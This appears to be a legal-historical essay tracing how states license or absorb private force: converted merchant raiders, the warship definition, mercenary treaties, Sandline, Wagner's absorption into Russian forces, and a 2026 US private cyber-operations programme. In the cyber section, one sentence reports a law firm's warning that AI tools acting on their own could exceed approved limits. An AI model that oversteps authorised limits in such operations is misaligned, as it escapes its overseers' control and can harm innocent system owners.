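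- The *Prinz Eitel Friedrich* reached Tsingtao, the German base in China. As Dawlish Chronicles' *A Liner turned raider* recounts, the navy fitted it with four 4-inch guns and smaller weapons from two old gunboats and commissioned it as a warship, under the former commander of one of them.

Germany voted against the Italian compromise of 1907, but that text would have allowed the *Kronprinz Wilhelm* to convert at sea, because the liner had left German waters before the war. It would have prohibited a conversion like that of the *Peterburg*, which left home after the fighting had begun. Germany was perhaps defending a wider freedom than it turned out to need for its liners in 1914.

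Germany also used that freedom on captured ships. Navypedia, an online naval reference work, lists three British vessels that became German raiders. One of them, the *Turritella*, was captured west of Colombo on 27 February 1917 and renamed the *Iltis*. A British sloop sank it off Aden on 5 March. It could not have reached a German port in six days, so the conversion must have taken place at sea. Article 6 could do little for neutrals in a case like this, because a notice in the German navy list would hardly have reached anyone before the ship sank.

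Germany used at least eleven auxiliary cruisers during the war, and Britain, with far more liners to choose from, used dozens. They sometimes fought each other, as when two British armed liners, the *Alcantara* and the *Andes*, helped to sink the German raider *Greif* off Bergen in February 1916. Britain also built up an Auxiliary Patrol of trawlers, yachts and other small craft to deal with mines and submarines. According to Hurd, it grew to nearly 4,000 vessels.

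The Convention probably had little direct influence on any of this. Under Article 7, it formally applied to nobody from April 1917 at the latest, because the United States entered the war then without having signed. The German navy nevertheless gave the *Prinz Eitel Friedrich* a naval commander and a regular commission, much as the Convention required. It may have done so because only a recognised warship could claim the rights of one, which gave governments a reason to meet the conditions even where the treaty did not bind them.

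Neutrals had to deal with the questions that the Hague conference left open. The US State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1914, Supplement* contains 35 documents on armed merchant ships and "the problem of conversion". The American War Claims Arbiter was still considering the conversion of merchant ships, and their conversion back, in *The Kronprinz Wilhelm and Other Vessels* (1929).

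### The modern definition and the American reversal

The 1907 conditions became the basis for the general definition of a warship. Under Article 8 of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, a warship belongs to a state's naval forces and bears the external marks of that state's warships. Its commander holds a government commission and appears in the Navy List, and its crew is under regular naval discipline. Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea keeps this structure but refers to "armed forces" instead of naval forces and allows any equivalent of the Navy List.

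The newer definitions leave out the duties to observe the laws of war and to announce a conversion. Omitting the first duty probably matters little, because the laws of war bind warships anyway. Omitting the second removes a safeguard for outsiders, although the 1907 rule set no deadline for the announcement.

The 1958 text was particularly significant for the United States, which had refused to sign the 1907 convention on conversion. Its delegate in 1907, Joseph Choate, had asked the conference to protect all innocent private property at sea from capture, even by navies. According to Crawford, twenty-one states voted for this, including Germany, and eleven voted against, including Britain, France, Russia and Japan. The others abstained or did not respond. The rule would have restricted conduct and left privateers with almost nothing to capture, but, as in 1856, other powers preferred to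 restrict who could make captures.

By then the policy no longer suited American interests very well. The naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan lobbied against it before the conference, arguing that a country with a strong navy should keep the right to attack enemy trade. Crawford thinks the government held to its old position partly to avoid appearing inconsistent. The government gave up the principle on 7 December 1941, when it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against all Japanese shipping. After that, it had no reason to keep rejecting the ban on privateering.

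The U.S. Navy's code of 1900 recognised armed vessels "cruising under lawful authority", a phrase broad enough to include privateers. Its 1955 manual on naval warfare adopted the Hague conditions in its definition of a warship. At the negotiations for the 1958 convention, the American delegation called the new definition "good and entirely acceptable". President Kennedy deposited the ratification on 12 April 1961. Crawford argues that this reversed a principle of American foreign policy dating from the 1790s, and that nobody at the time seems to have noticed.

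Crawford is persuasive about the policy, but the legal change was narrower. Article 8 defines a warship for the purposes of the 1958 convention and contains no promise to stop issuing letters of marque. An American privateer would not be a warship under this definition and would lack a warship's rights, but it is less clear that merely granting the licence would break the convention. Crawford says that the United States renounced privateering only "by implication".

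Congress also keeps its constitutional power to grant letters of marque. Crawford explains that a new statute authorising privateers would prevail over an earlier treaty in American courts, even if it put the United States in breach of its obligations to other countries.

### The end of private licences and the survival of raiding

Licensed private capture for profit ended among the parties, and Crawford finds that privateering ceased to be a matter of international concern after 1907. The Convention was only partly responsible, because privateering had almost ended already. In 1898 Spain and the United States both did without it, although neither was a party to the Declaration of Paris. The six conditions probably made a revival harder, because a government could no longer pass off a lightly supervised shipowner as part of its navy.

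Attacks on merchant ships continued under naval command. Hurd calls the German campaign by surface cruisers and auxiliary cruisers a comparative failure and records that the cruisers' captures in the opening months killed no one. Germany then turned to submarines, which put merchant sailors in much greater danger than the converted liners had. Submarines had no room for the crews of the ships they sank, and they increasingly attacked without warning. Yet they were public warships with naval commanders and disciplined crews. If the 1907 conditions had applied to them, the only one they would clearly have failed was Article 5, which concerns conduct under the laws of war.

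Governments gained control over the raiders, since they appointed the commanders and could punish the crews, but distance limited that control in practice. The *Kronprinz Wilhelm* was at large from August 1914 until the United States interned it in April 1915, and for most of that time its captain must have decided for himself which ships to stop.

Article 1 makes the flag state's responsibility a condition of warship status, so injured owners had a clearer claim against a state than in 1812. The *Prinz Eitel Friedrich* sank an American sailing ship, the *William P. Frye*, in January 1915. The United States raised the matter with Germany, which promised compensation, so the owners did not have to find the raider's backers and sue them for a bond.

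## Mercenary treaties and the enrolment of hired fighters, from Sandline to Wagner

The 1907 convention let a merchant ship act as a warship once a state had taken command of it. Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, includes a similar exception in its definition of mercenaries. A foreigner who fights for pay is not a mercenary if he belongs to the army he fights for.

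Article 47 denies mercenaries combatant and prisoner-of-war status. A state that captures an ordinary enemy soldier may not punish him merely for having fought, but it may punish a mercenary for this under its own criminal law. The Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the state must try him first. The Protocol does not make it a crime to be a mercenary.

### The six conditions of Article 47

The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, reprints the definition in its casebook. A person is a mercenary only if all six of these statements are true:

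- (a) Someone recruited him specially, at home or abroad, to fight in an armed conflict.
- (b) He does in fact take a direct part in the fighting.
- (c) He fights essentially for private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised him substantially more than it pays its own soldiers of similar rank and function.
- (d) He is neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory that a party controls.
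- (e) He is not a member of the armed forces of a party to the conflict.
- (f) No state outside the conflict has sent him on official duty as a member of its armed forces.

A man is not legally a mercenary unless he meets every condition. Condition (b) excludes instructors, mechanics and guards who do not fight. Condition (c) is probably the hardest to prove, because it concerns both motive and money. Bamigboye and Kinsey (2026), in *Beyond the 'mercenary' label*, point out that greed can overlap with ideology, loyalty or a taste for adventure, and that pay may reach a fighter through intermediaries. Condition (d) is easier to check, but a government can get around it by granting the man citizenship. In his last report, in 2003, a UN expert on mercenaries listed changes of nationality among the loopholes.

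The hiring state can make condition (e) false by enrolling the foreigner in its own armed forces, and a third state can make condition (f) false by enrolling him in its forces and sending him. Licensing a contractor should not be enough to make either condition false, because the contractor's employees are still outside the armed forces.

Article 43 of the Protocol complicates this because it defines armed forces quite broadly. They include all organised groups and units under a command that is responsible to a party to the conflict for its subordinates' conduct, and they must have an internal disciplinary system. These requirements resemble the 1907 conditions on command and discipline. A group might meet Article 43's requirements without formal enrolment, and its members would then not be mercenaries even if the government denied any connection to them.

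### The African and UN conventions

Two further treaties made mercenary activity a crime. The Organisation of African Unity (OAU), the predecessor of the African Union, adopted its Convention for the Elimination of Mercenarism in Africa a month after the Protocol. The UN General Assembly adopted a worldwide convention in December 1989, but it came into force only in October 2001. Unlike Article 47, which covers only wars between states, both conventions also apply to civil wars.

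Perovic (2021), in *What Laws Constrain This Russian Private Military Company?*, compares the definitions. The one in the African convention keeps the six conditions but requires only a motive of private gain, with no comparison to soldiers' pay. The convention classes mercenarism as a crime against peace and security in Africa and calls for the severest penalties under each state's law, including death. A separate offence covers sheltering, organising, financing, equipping or training bands of mercenaries, but only when done to oppose self-determination, or the stability or territorial integrity of "another State". A government that hires foreigners to defend itself at home is therefore largely outside that offence.

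The 1989 convention keeps the test of higher pay but moves direct participation from the definition to the offence. When Cuba joined, it objected that the pay comparison was pointless because any material reward should be enough. The convention makes it an offence to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, and Article 5 forbids the parties themselves to do these things. A second definition applies outside armed conflict, to people recruited to join in violence meant to overthrow a government or break up a state. It excludes anyone a state has sent "on official duty", without requiring them to belong to its armed forces. On a literal reading, a state's authorisation could be enough to exempt someone from this definition.

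Few states have joined the treaty. The *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries* had 37 parties in September 2025, according to the United Nations' status list, only five more than at the start of 2010. Armenia was the most recent to join, in November 2020. Ukraine and Mali are parties, but Russia, the United States, Britain, France and China are not. Germany, Nigeria and Angola signed in 1990 but never ratified.

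Colombia may be the next state to join the convention. Infobae's *La ONU alertó por aumento de mercenarios colombianos y auge de trata* (2026) reports that President Gustavo Petro signed a law approving it on 17 March 2026. UN experts who had just visited the country urged its Constitutional Court to speed up its review of the law.

African membership of the 1977 convention is uneven too. Perovic found that Libya, Rwanda and Sudan had ratified it, while the Central African Republic and Madagascar had joined neither convention.

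### Why governments left a way out

The explanation lies partly in whom African governments wanted to stop. From 1960 onwards, white mercenaries fought for the secession of Katanga from the Congo and of Biafra from Nigeria, and colonial powers used them against independence movements. Antonio Cassese, an Italian delegate at the conference that wrote the Protocol, explains in *Mercenaries* (1980) that the existing international law left the status of mercenaries in a civil war to national law. A government could therefore treat the mercenaries on its own side as regular troops and those on the rebel side as criminals.

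Many African states were content with the first half of that arrangement. They used hired foreigners in their security services and to train their troops, and Cassese says this made some of them reluctant to accept rules that might end the practice altogether. In June 1978, a year after the Protocol, Zaire was reportedly recruiting Europeans and South Africans for an elite force to defend its Shaba province. In 1964 the OAU had told the Congolese government to stop recruiting mercenaries to fight its own rebels, but its later resolutions concentrated on mercenary attacks on established states.

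Socialist countries wanted to ban only mercenaries who fought national liberation movements, while other delegations opposed mercenaries in general. The text developed from a Nigerian proposal, and the heads of the Nigerian and American delegations did most of the negotiating. The conference adopted by consensus a definition that applies to every side in a war.

Without the conditions on membership, such a broad definition might have covered people whom many governments regarded as legitimate soldiers. France had recruited foreigners into its Foreign Legion since 1831, and Cassese treats the Legion as an integral part of the French army. Cuba had regular troops in Angola, and its opponents were beginning to call them mercenaries. Condition (e) protects a government that enrols foreigners, and condition (f) protects troops sent by an ally. Cassese does not report delegates giving these reasons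 in debate, so the reasons are inferred from their positions.

The United States presumably preferred a narrow definition of a mercenary, and this may have pushed in the same direction. In June 1976 a court in Luanda convicted thirteen British and American mercenaries who had fought against the Angolan government, and sentenced four of them to death. An American official responded that serving as a mercenary was not a crime in international law, and that the United States had treated mercenaries like other combatants since it captured Hessian troops in its War of Independence.

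### Sandline in Papua New Guinea

In January 1997 Papua New Guinea hired Sandline International, a British-run private military company, to help defeat secessionists on the island of Bougainville. Private military companies sell armed force, military training or military support. The price was $36 million, half of it in advance. According to Bamigboye and Kinsey, the contract required Sandline's personnel to become "Special Constables" and carry identity cards, which gave them an official role in the state and helped to weaken the claim that they were mercenaries.

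Papua New Guinea probably did not need this clause to escape a treaty. Bougainville was an internal conflict, so Article 47 did not apply, and the UN convention was not yet in force. If Article 47 had applied, the clause might not have worked, because a special constable is a police officer and condition (e) concerns membership of the armed forces. The Protocol allows a state to incorporate armed police into its forces, but the state must then notify the other parties to the conflict. The title was probably more useful at home, where it gave foreigners some authority to carry weapons and let ministers deny that they had hired mercenaries.

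The denial convinced few people. In March the commander of the country's army, Jerry Singirok, denounced the contract, detained Sandline's men and demanded that the prime minister, Julius Chan, resign. Chan stood aside, and the company's soldiers left the country without fighting on Bougainville.

Giving Sandline's men an official title had not made them acceptable to the army or the public. Sandline then claimed the unpaid half of its fee. Papua New Guinea argued that the contract was illegal under its constitution, but in October 1998 an arbitral tribunal ruled that a state could not use its own law to avoid such an agreement and that Papua New Guinea owed the money.

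Executive Outcomes, a South African company that supplied many of Sandline's men, had gone further, fighting for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone in the 1990s. Angola, which had put foreign mercenaries on trial in 1976, now hired foreigners to fight its own rebels. This fits Cassese's account rather well, because African governments had objected to mercenaries who fought against them and were less troubled by those on their own side.

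### The Wagner Group becomes part of the state

The Wagner Group began as a nominally private military company with close ties to the Russian state. It appeared around 2014, when its men took part in Russia's takeover of Crimea and fought alongside separatists in eastern Ukraine. It later worked in Syria, Libya, Sudan, the Central African Republic and Mali. Gurin notes in *From Wagner to Africa Corps* that it drew on the Russian state budget, used military transport and recruited in prisons, yet officially stayed outside the armed forces. In Ukraine it used almost 50,000 prisoners.

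In June 2023 Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister, ordered all "volunteer detachments" to sign contracts with his ministry. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran Wagner, refused. Wouters (2024) thinks Prigozhin saw the order as a hostile takeover of his company. Later that month his men occupied the centre of Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow, then turned back after he reached a deal with the Kremlin.

President Putin gave the fighters a choice between going to Belarus, going home, and signing with the Defence Ministry or another security agency. About 3,000 went to Belarus, but fewer than 1,000 were still there by February 2024.

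On 23 August 2023, Prigozhin and Wagner's field commander, Dmitry Utkin, died in a plane crash. That same day, a new Telegram channel announced that Russia had created an Africa Corps "as part of the Russian Defence Ministry". Wagner's men in Africa had to sign contracts with the ministry or leave the country where they were serving, according to New America's *The Wagner Group Legacy* (2024). A general from Russian military intelligence took charge.

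The National Guard, an internal security force that answers directly to the president, took in other Wagner units. On 25 December 2023 Putin signed a law that let it form volunteer detachments. By February 2024 it was absorbing three of Wagner's assault detachments, according to British officials cited in the Kyiv Independent's *UK Defense Ministry*. It was reportedly offering volunteers six-month contracts for Ukraine and nine-month contracts for Africa.

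The private companies did not disappear entirely. Redut, Wagner's main successor in Ukraine, is a front for recruitment by military intelligence, and its recruiters have admitted on the phone that it is a "fake company". Wouters reports that recruits to such firms must first sign with the Defence Ministry. They therefore have both an official contract and a nominal private employer, which makes their legal status harder to determine.

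The Defence Ministry replaced Wagner in Syria in late 2023 and in Libya in early 2024, and its Africa Corps finished replacing Wagner in Mali in June 2025. British defence intelligence estimated in an update published by the Kyiv Post (2025) that the new force in Mali numbered about 2,000, compared with 2,500 under Wagner. It had brought more than 100 pieces of major equipment, including tanks, rocket launchers and bombers. New America estimated only 1,000 Russian irregulars in September 2024, down from 2,000 in early 2023, so these troop figures are not very firm. According to the same British update, Wagner was still operating independently in the Central African Republic, with about 2,000 people, and in Belarus, with about 300.

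New America describes the Russians killed in an ambush near Tinzaouaten in northern Mali in July 2024 as members of the Africa Corps, though the British date the full handover from Wagner to eleven months later. Many of the dead had fought for Wagner. Fighters probably moved to the Africa Corps one contract at a time, while both names were in use.

### Three fighters under the definitions

Enrolment makes much more difference to a Russian fighter in Mali than to one in Ukraine. The table shows how the conditions apply to a Russian who served with Wagner in each country, and to the one in Mali after he joined the Africa Corps.

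| | With Wagner in Ukraine | With Wagner in Mali | In the Africa Corps in Mali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main treaty | Article 47 | 1989 convention | 1989 convention |
| Recruited to fight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fights for gain, at higher pay | Hard to prove | Likely, but hard to prove | Likely, but hard to prove |
| Foreign to the conflict | No | Yes | Yes, unless Russia is a party |
| Outside the parties' armed forces | Disputed | Officially yes | Yes, unless Russia is a party |
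| Not sent by an outside state as its soldier | Does not arise | Officially yes | No |
| Mercenary? | No | Probably | Almost certainly not |

A Russian hired to fight in Ukraine is not a mercenary, because the definition excludes nationals of a party to the war. Perovic reached the same result under Ukraine's criminal code, which has a similar test. Russia therefore did not need to enrol such fighters in its forces to keep them from being classed as mercenaries. Enrolment can matter for foreigners in the Russian ranks, such as the Cubans and Nepalese whom Wouters mentions. It also protects the foreigners who joined Ukraine's International Legion. Russia called them mercenaries and refused to recognise them as combatants, but they are members of the Ukrainian forces, so under condition (e) they are not mercenaries.

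Mali's government is fighting Tuareg separatists and jihadist groups. This is an internal conflict, so Article 47 does not apply, but Mali has been a party to the 1989 convention since 2002. A Russian with Wagner was foreign, came to fight and officially belonged to no army. If a prosecutor could show that he fought essentially for money and earned far more than a Malian soldier of similar rank, he would be a mercenary under the convention, and Mali would be in breach of its Article 5 for using him. In practice, the Malian government, which had invited him, would have had to bring the case.

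When a Russian fighter joins the Africa Corps, Russia can say that it has sent him on official duty as a member of its armed forces. Even if Russia's fighting in Mali makes it a party to the conflict, he still falls outside the definition of a mercenary, because he is a national of a party and a member of its forces. The remaining doubt is whether his contract makes him a soldier, since a person can work for a defence ministry without being one. A prosecutor could ask whether he has a rank and is subject to military discipline.

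Wagner's earlier status complicated accountability because calling its men mercenaries meant arguing that they were not on official Russian service, while holding Russia responsible required showing how closely it controlled them. Gurin thinks Wagner already fitted Article 43's description of armed forces, because it had a hierarchy and operated with Russian troops. But he warns that if Wagner counts only as a state actor, the UN's working group on mercenaries could not deal with it, and individual fighters might avoid accountability by invoking the state's role. He would therefore keep both the mercenary and state-actor descriptions available.

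### Whether Russia was escaping the treaties

There is some circumstantial evidence that the treaties influenced Russia. Syria, Libya and Mali, where the Defence Ministry replaced Wagner, are all parties to the 1989 convention. The Central African Republic, where Wagner stayed, is not. Belarus is a party and also kept some Wagner men, but to train its army rather than to fight. This pattern is consistent with Russia wanting to keep its partners from breaching Article 5.

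The pattern is probably a coincidence. Wagner had been unusually hard to remove from the Central African Republic, where it controlled customs posts, ran smuggling networks and protected the president. No host government had shown any wish to prosecute Wagner, and Perovic found that states rarely try to prosecute mercenaries at all. Russia is not a party to the convention. Its criminal code does prohibit mercenary activity, but the authorities ignored a 2019 complaint alleging that Wagner men had tortured and killed a Syrian.

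The desire for control explains more. It predates the mutiny, since Shoigu's order came first and helped to provoke it. The order applied to volunteer units in general, whose Russian members in Ukraine already fell outside the definition of a mercenary. After the mutiny, Russia dismissed or arrested several of Prigozhin's patrons in the Defence Ministry and divided his businesses among three intelligence and security agencies. Wouters says Russia deliberately avoided creating another company as large as Wagner. British defence intelligence also describes the changes in Africa as an effort to centralise control and reduce the threat from independent companies.

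New America argues that enrolment also makes it easier to hold Russia directly responsible for atrocities, because the chain of command is clearer. Russia could no longer deny that the men were its own. A government mainly worried about lawsuits would have wanted to avoid this. Russia seems to have accepted it because a private army had nearly reached Moscow, and taking the men outside the mercenary treaties seems to have been a side effect.

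### Whether the violence changed

Closer control did not obviously make the force less brutal. According to New America, an August 2024 report by ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, found that violence linked to the new force had increased since Prigozhin's death. Throughout 2023 and 2024, Telegram channels connected with Russian paramilitaries published images from Mali of beheadings, mutilations and burning villages.

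Much of the command structure and many of the fighters came from Wagner, so a sudden change in behaviour would have been surprising. But the increase does not show that enrolment made things worse. The Russians were also taking on larger operations, including the capture of the northern town of Kidal, and a count of violent events includes both battles and attacks on civilians. The figures also date from before the handover was completed in June 2025, so they are a better guide to the transition than to the Africa Corps at full strength in Mali.

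### Replacing the label with rules on conduct

Bamigboye and Kinsey argue that the law should focus on what people do rather than on who is a mercenary. They point to the trial of Rolf Steiner, a German who had fought with rebels in southern Sudan. In 1971 a Sudanese court observed that the offences it was applying began with the word "whosoever", so it made no difference whether Steiner was a mercenary. A British inquiry, the Diplock Report, likewise concluded that one could define mercenaries only by what they did, not by their motives.

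The Luanda trial of 1976 has also been claimed as a precedent, because it pointed towards the liability of organisers and financiers. It is a less convincing example because the court convicted the defendants of "mercenarism" as well as other crimes, and Cassese doubted that the Angolan penal code contained such an offence. The court seems to have punished them partly for being mercenaries.

A Finnish case supports the argument better. In 2025 a court convicted Yan Petrovsky of war crimes. Finland has not joined the 1989 convention and has no separate offence of mercenarism, so whether he counted as a mercenary did not matter. The same law would apply to a fighter in Wagner, the Africa Corps or any regular army.

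Bamigboye and Kinsey propose a new offence aimed at the system that outsources organised violence while avoiding responsibility for it. The offence would cover recruiters and financiers without requiring proof of anyone's motives. But outsourcing still implies a private supplier. If a state takes the supplier into its army, as Russia did, its lawyers could argue that the violence is no longer outsourced. The proposal would therefore cover Wagner more easily than the present definition does, but perhaps not the Africa Corps.

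They also suggest ways to repair the existing test. "Private gain" could include mining rights and shares of revenue. Once a prosecutor had proved that a foreigner was recruited to fight and did so, the accused would have to produce some evidence that he belonged to an army or was on official duty. The prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This would help against a fighter whose government denies knowing him, but not against one who could show the court a genuine military contract.

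The mercenary label still has some use. War crimes law usually helps only after someone has committed a crime, but the 1989 convention also prohibits recruiting and training mercenaries, so a state can act before they leave. This matters in Colombia, where UN experts have warned of "predatory recruitment". Soldiers there often retire after twenty years on small pensions, and recruiters offer them between $2,000 and $6,000 a month. According to Infobae, more than 10,000 Colombians may be working in military and security operations abroad, but it is hard to establish how many are volunteers, lawful contractors or mercenaries in the strict sense. The label gives Colombia a reason to act against recruiters, though this uncertainty would make prosecutions difficult.

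Some objections to mercenaries have little to do with war crimes. Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, the UN expert who complained about changes of nationality, wanted mercenary activity to be a crime in itself because it threatened peoples' self-determination. His 2003 report, which the ICRC reprints, also proposed covering mercenaries employed by military companies. The African Union kept the label when it wrote a new definition into a 2014 protocol, though *Crime of Mercenarism* questions whether that definition is adequate. Perovic worries, by contrast, that broader bans could discourage legitimate security firms while leaving companies like Wagner untouched.

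Since 2017, governments in a UN working group have discussed how to regulate private military and security companies. Existing international standards for the industry, such as the Montreux Document, are largely non-binding. At its December 2025 meeting in Geneva, the group produced the fifth draft of an international framework for these companies and for mercenary-related actors. The group cannot amend Article 47, because only the states that are parties to the Protocol can do that, through the Protocol's own amendment procedure. Even a binding agreement would leave a gap if it regulated only companies, because a government could still enrol a company's fighters in its army.

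## Companies authorised to carry out cyber operations without joining the state

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that allows American companies to break into the computers of foreign criminal groups if federal officials approve each operation beforehand. The companies remain private, whereas Russia gained control over Wagner's fighters by enrolling them.

This went further than the administration had seemed to intend. Its cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to involve companies in disrupting hostile networks, but Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, denied that he meant companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", as CyberScoop reported. The main argument for using companies is that the government has too few hackers. Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, cites the analyst Tom Uren, who argues that the FBI can pursue only the highest-priority criminal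 groups, while the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command concentrate on other threats.

### How a company gets permission

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) gives the programme to the National Coordination Center, a federal hub for operations against international crime. Two directors run it, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. An operation goes through six steps:

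1. The company passes vetting of its technical skill, its record in cyber operations, its premises and its staff.
2. It signs a contract with one of the two departments. The department may demand a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks the contract.
3. It looks for targets. It may make commercial agreements with other businesses, which pass on information about threats they have met in their normal work, and with federal, state and local agencies. It must disclose these agreements to the Center.
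4. It proposes an operation on a standard template. Officials check that the target qualifies and that the plan does not collide with the work of other agencies, including the State Department and the intelligence services. If the plan affects an American or raises a question of international law, the Justice Department reviews it and any necessary authorisation, such as a court order, must come first.
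5. The two directors give written approval and direction.
6. The company carries out the operation under federal supervision. If it finds that it has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by entering an American's computer, it must stop and notify the Center at once.

The memorandum covers two kinds of operation. In a cyber surveillance operation, the company secretly enters a system without the owner's permission, mainly to collect information, such as a ransomware gang's list of victims. It may cause some temporary disruption while gaining access, but must not intend to do physical damage or make the system unusable. A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems, the data on them or the infrastructure they control, for example by wiping the gang's servers.

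Companies may target only foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against Americans, the US government or US interests. They may not target a group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under that government's direction. Officials are to assume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Hardy complains that these limits exclude the state-linked hackers who do the most damage, but the word "wholly" seems to let companies target a gang that takes a government's orders only some of the time.

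The law firm Steptoe raises the harder case of scam centres in Southeast Asia, where American authorities have accused several politicians of protecting the centres and profiting from them. It is unclear how much protection would make a scam centre state-controlled. If officials judged this wrongly, a private American company could end up attacking part of a foreign government.

The two directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Since every operation needs their approval, this effectively bans such operations within the programme. But the rule is worded as a limit on the power delegated to the directors, so a more senior official might claim to have kept the power to approve them. The rule also requires the directors to predict an operation's effects, and states do not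 agree on when a cyber operation becomes a use of force.

### Whether the programme has started

The memorandum gave the directors 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to write the operating procedures, and no operation can go ahead without them. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, published in August by CSIS, a Washington think tank, warned that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort".

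It is not publicly clear whether the directors met the deadline. On 15 October, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved how to pay companies or protect them. Six days later, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) still described the programme as something the Center had been told to build. Companies were therefore probably not yet carrying out operations in late October. The procedures must follow a classified annex, so the government could have finished them without publishing them in full.

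The first status report is due in February 2027. One of its two recipients is the National Cyber Director, but Trump removed Cairncross from that post in November. According to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is filling in until the Senate considers a successor.

### The bills in Congress

The programme relies on existing law, and Congress has not passed a statute to support it. Some members would prefer to revive letters of marque. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to license private action against overseas scam operations. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill defines a criminal enterprise broadly enough to include foreign governments. The House referred it to its Foreign Affairs Committee.

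Senator Mike Lee followed in December 2025 with a bill to license private citizens to act against drug cartels on land and sea. On 15 July 2026, four weeks before the memorandum, he introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* in the U.S. Senate, and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a House version. The President could license "privately equipped" people and companies to disrupt foreign hackers and seize their assets, using malware if necessary. Every licence holder would have to post a bond, in an amount set by the President, and keep a log for five years.

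Policy Soup's *S. 5000 (119th) Legislative Design* records that the Senate sent Lee's bill to its Foreign Relations Committee. By September Hardy thought the bill was "going nowhere", and there is no sign that either chamber has voted on any of these bills.

### Comparison with a privateer's licence

Lee's bill follows the old model, as seen in the American rules of 1812, much more closely than the memorandum does.

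| | Privateer, 1812 | Company under the memorandum | Licence holder under Lee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target? | The captain, from among enemy ships | The company proposes and two federal directors decide | The President lists the threats and the holder chooses among them |
| Who pays? | The ship's owners | Not settled | The holder, perhaps helped by bounties |
| Who keeps the proceeds? | Owners and crew, once a court approves the capture | No provision for the company to keep any | Bounties for the holder, and unspent funds to the Crime Victims Fund |
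| Who answers for mistakes? | Owners, commander and ship, in an American court | The company risks its bond, and the contract settles the rest | The holder risks a bond, but nobody can sue over acts the licence expressly authorises |

A privateer's captain could attack any enemy merchant ship he met, whereas a company under the memorandum needs approval for each operation. The company's customers may still influence which targets it proposes. A bank that had lost money to a ransomware gang could make a commercial agreement with a participating company and share what it knew, and the company could then propose an attack on the gang. Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations*, a law-firm briefing, describes this as "a novel avenue for response" for victims. The memorandum does not specify whether such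 customers may pay for a proposal. If they may, most of the proposals that reach the directors could concern criminals who have harmed companies able to pay.

The memorandum has no equivalent of prize money, and Hardy sees no apparent financial incentive for companies to join. Lee, by contrast, advertised his bill as "splitting the profits with the federal government" (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, 2026). Under the bill, licence holders can claim bounties, which the President may fund by taking up to 15% of the assets they recover. Any recovered funds not spent on bounties or on rewards for informants go to the Crime Victims Fund, a federal fund. Read literally, these terms give licence holders only bounties, although a 15% limit on the government's share would make little sense unless the holders kept the rest. The bill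 is also meant to return stolen money to American victims, but does not specify how.

Lee's bill also omits the prize court, where a ship's owner could contest the capture. Someone whose cryptocurrency a licensed hacker had seized by mistake would get no such hearing, and could not sue the hacker if the licence expressly authorised the seizure. The bill therefore revives the private incentive of privateering without the two main protections for the people targeted.

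The memorandum does not protect victims much better. The privateer's bond of 1812 secured payment for damage to other people. A company forfeits the bond of 2026 for breaching its contract, though Hardy notes that the memorandum does not define a breach, and nothing reserves the money for victims. The memorandum also states that it gives nobody a right enforceable against the United States, its officers or its agents. If a company wiped an innocent business's server, the owner would need a claim under some other law. Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* advises companies to look closely at how their contracts divide liability and litigation costs.

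Mistakes could also happen faster than supervisors can stop them. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that AI tools acting on their own could exceed the approved limits and make a company forfeit its bond "at machine speed". The requirement to stop and report helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

### Privateering or contracting

Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* treats the programme as a return to privateering, and Hardy notes that CNN called the participants "cyber privateers". The comparison has some merit, because the government is short of hackers, as the young United States was short of warships, and is asking private firms to supply the skill and equipment, possibly under bond. The article also describes a wider drift towards mobilising civilians for cyber conflict, and notes that China revised its defence mobilisation law sixteen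 days later.

Hardy and several law firms interpret the programme as a contractor arrangement. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment Of Program For Private-Sector Participation In Cyber Operations* describes it as a framework for "contractor-supported cyber operations" and stresses that it does not appear to permit "hack back", in which a company retaliates against its attackers on its own initiative.

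The memorandum requires federal control for a legal reason. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, but exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity of a law enforcement agency. This exception is status-based, because whether an intrusion is a crime depends on whose activity it is. The memorandum therefore describes the companies' work as part of operations "carried out by Federal law enforcement". According to Hardy, no court has tested whether the exception extends to a private company acting for the government. The more freedom a company had, the weaker its claim to the exception would be, so the government has to supervise the companies closely to protect them from prosecution at home.

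The memorandum's text describes contracting more than privateering. The two overlap, because the government supervised privateers too, and their business has itself been called contracting out. But privateer captains were free to choose their victims and received a share of the prize, and the memorandum provides for neither. How the companies will be paid is still undecided. If the departments chose to give them a percentage of the money they recovered, the programme would come much closer to privateering, even if an official approved every target.

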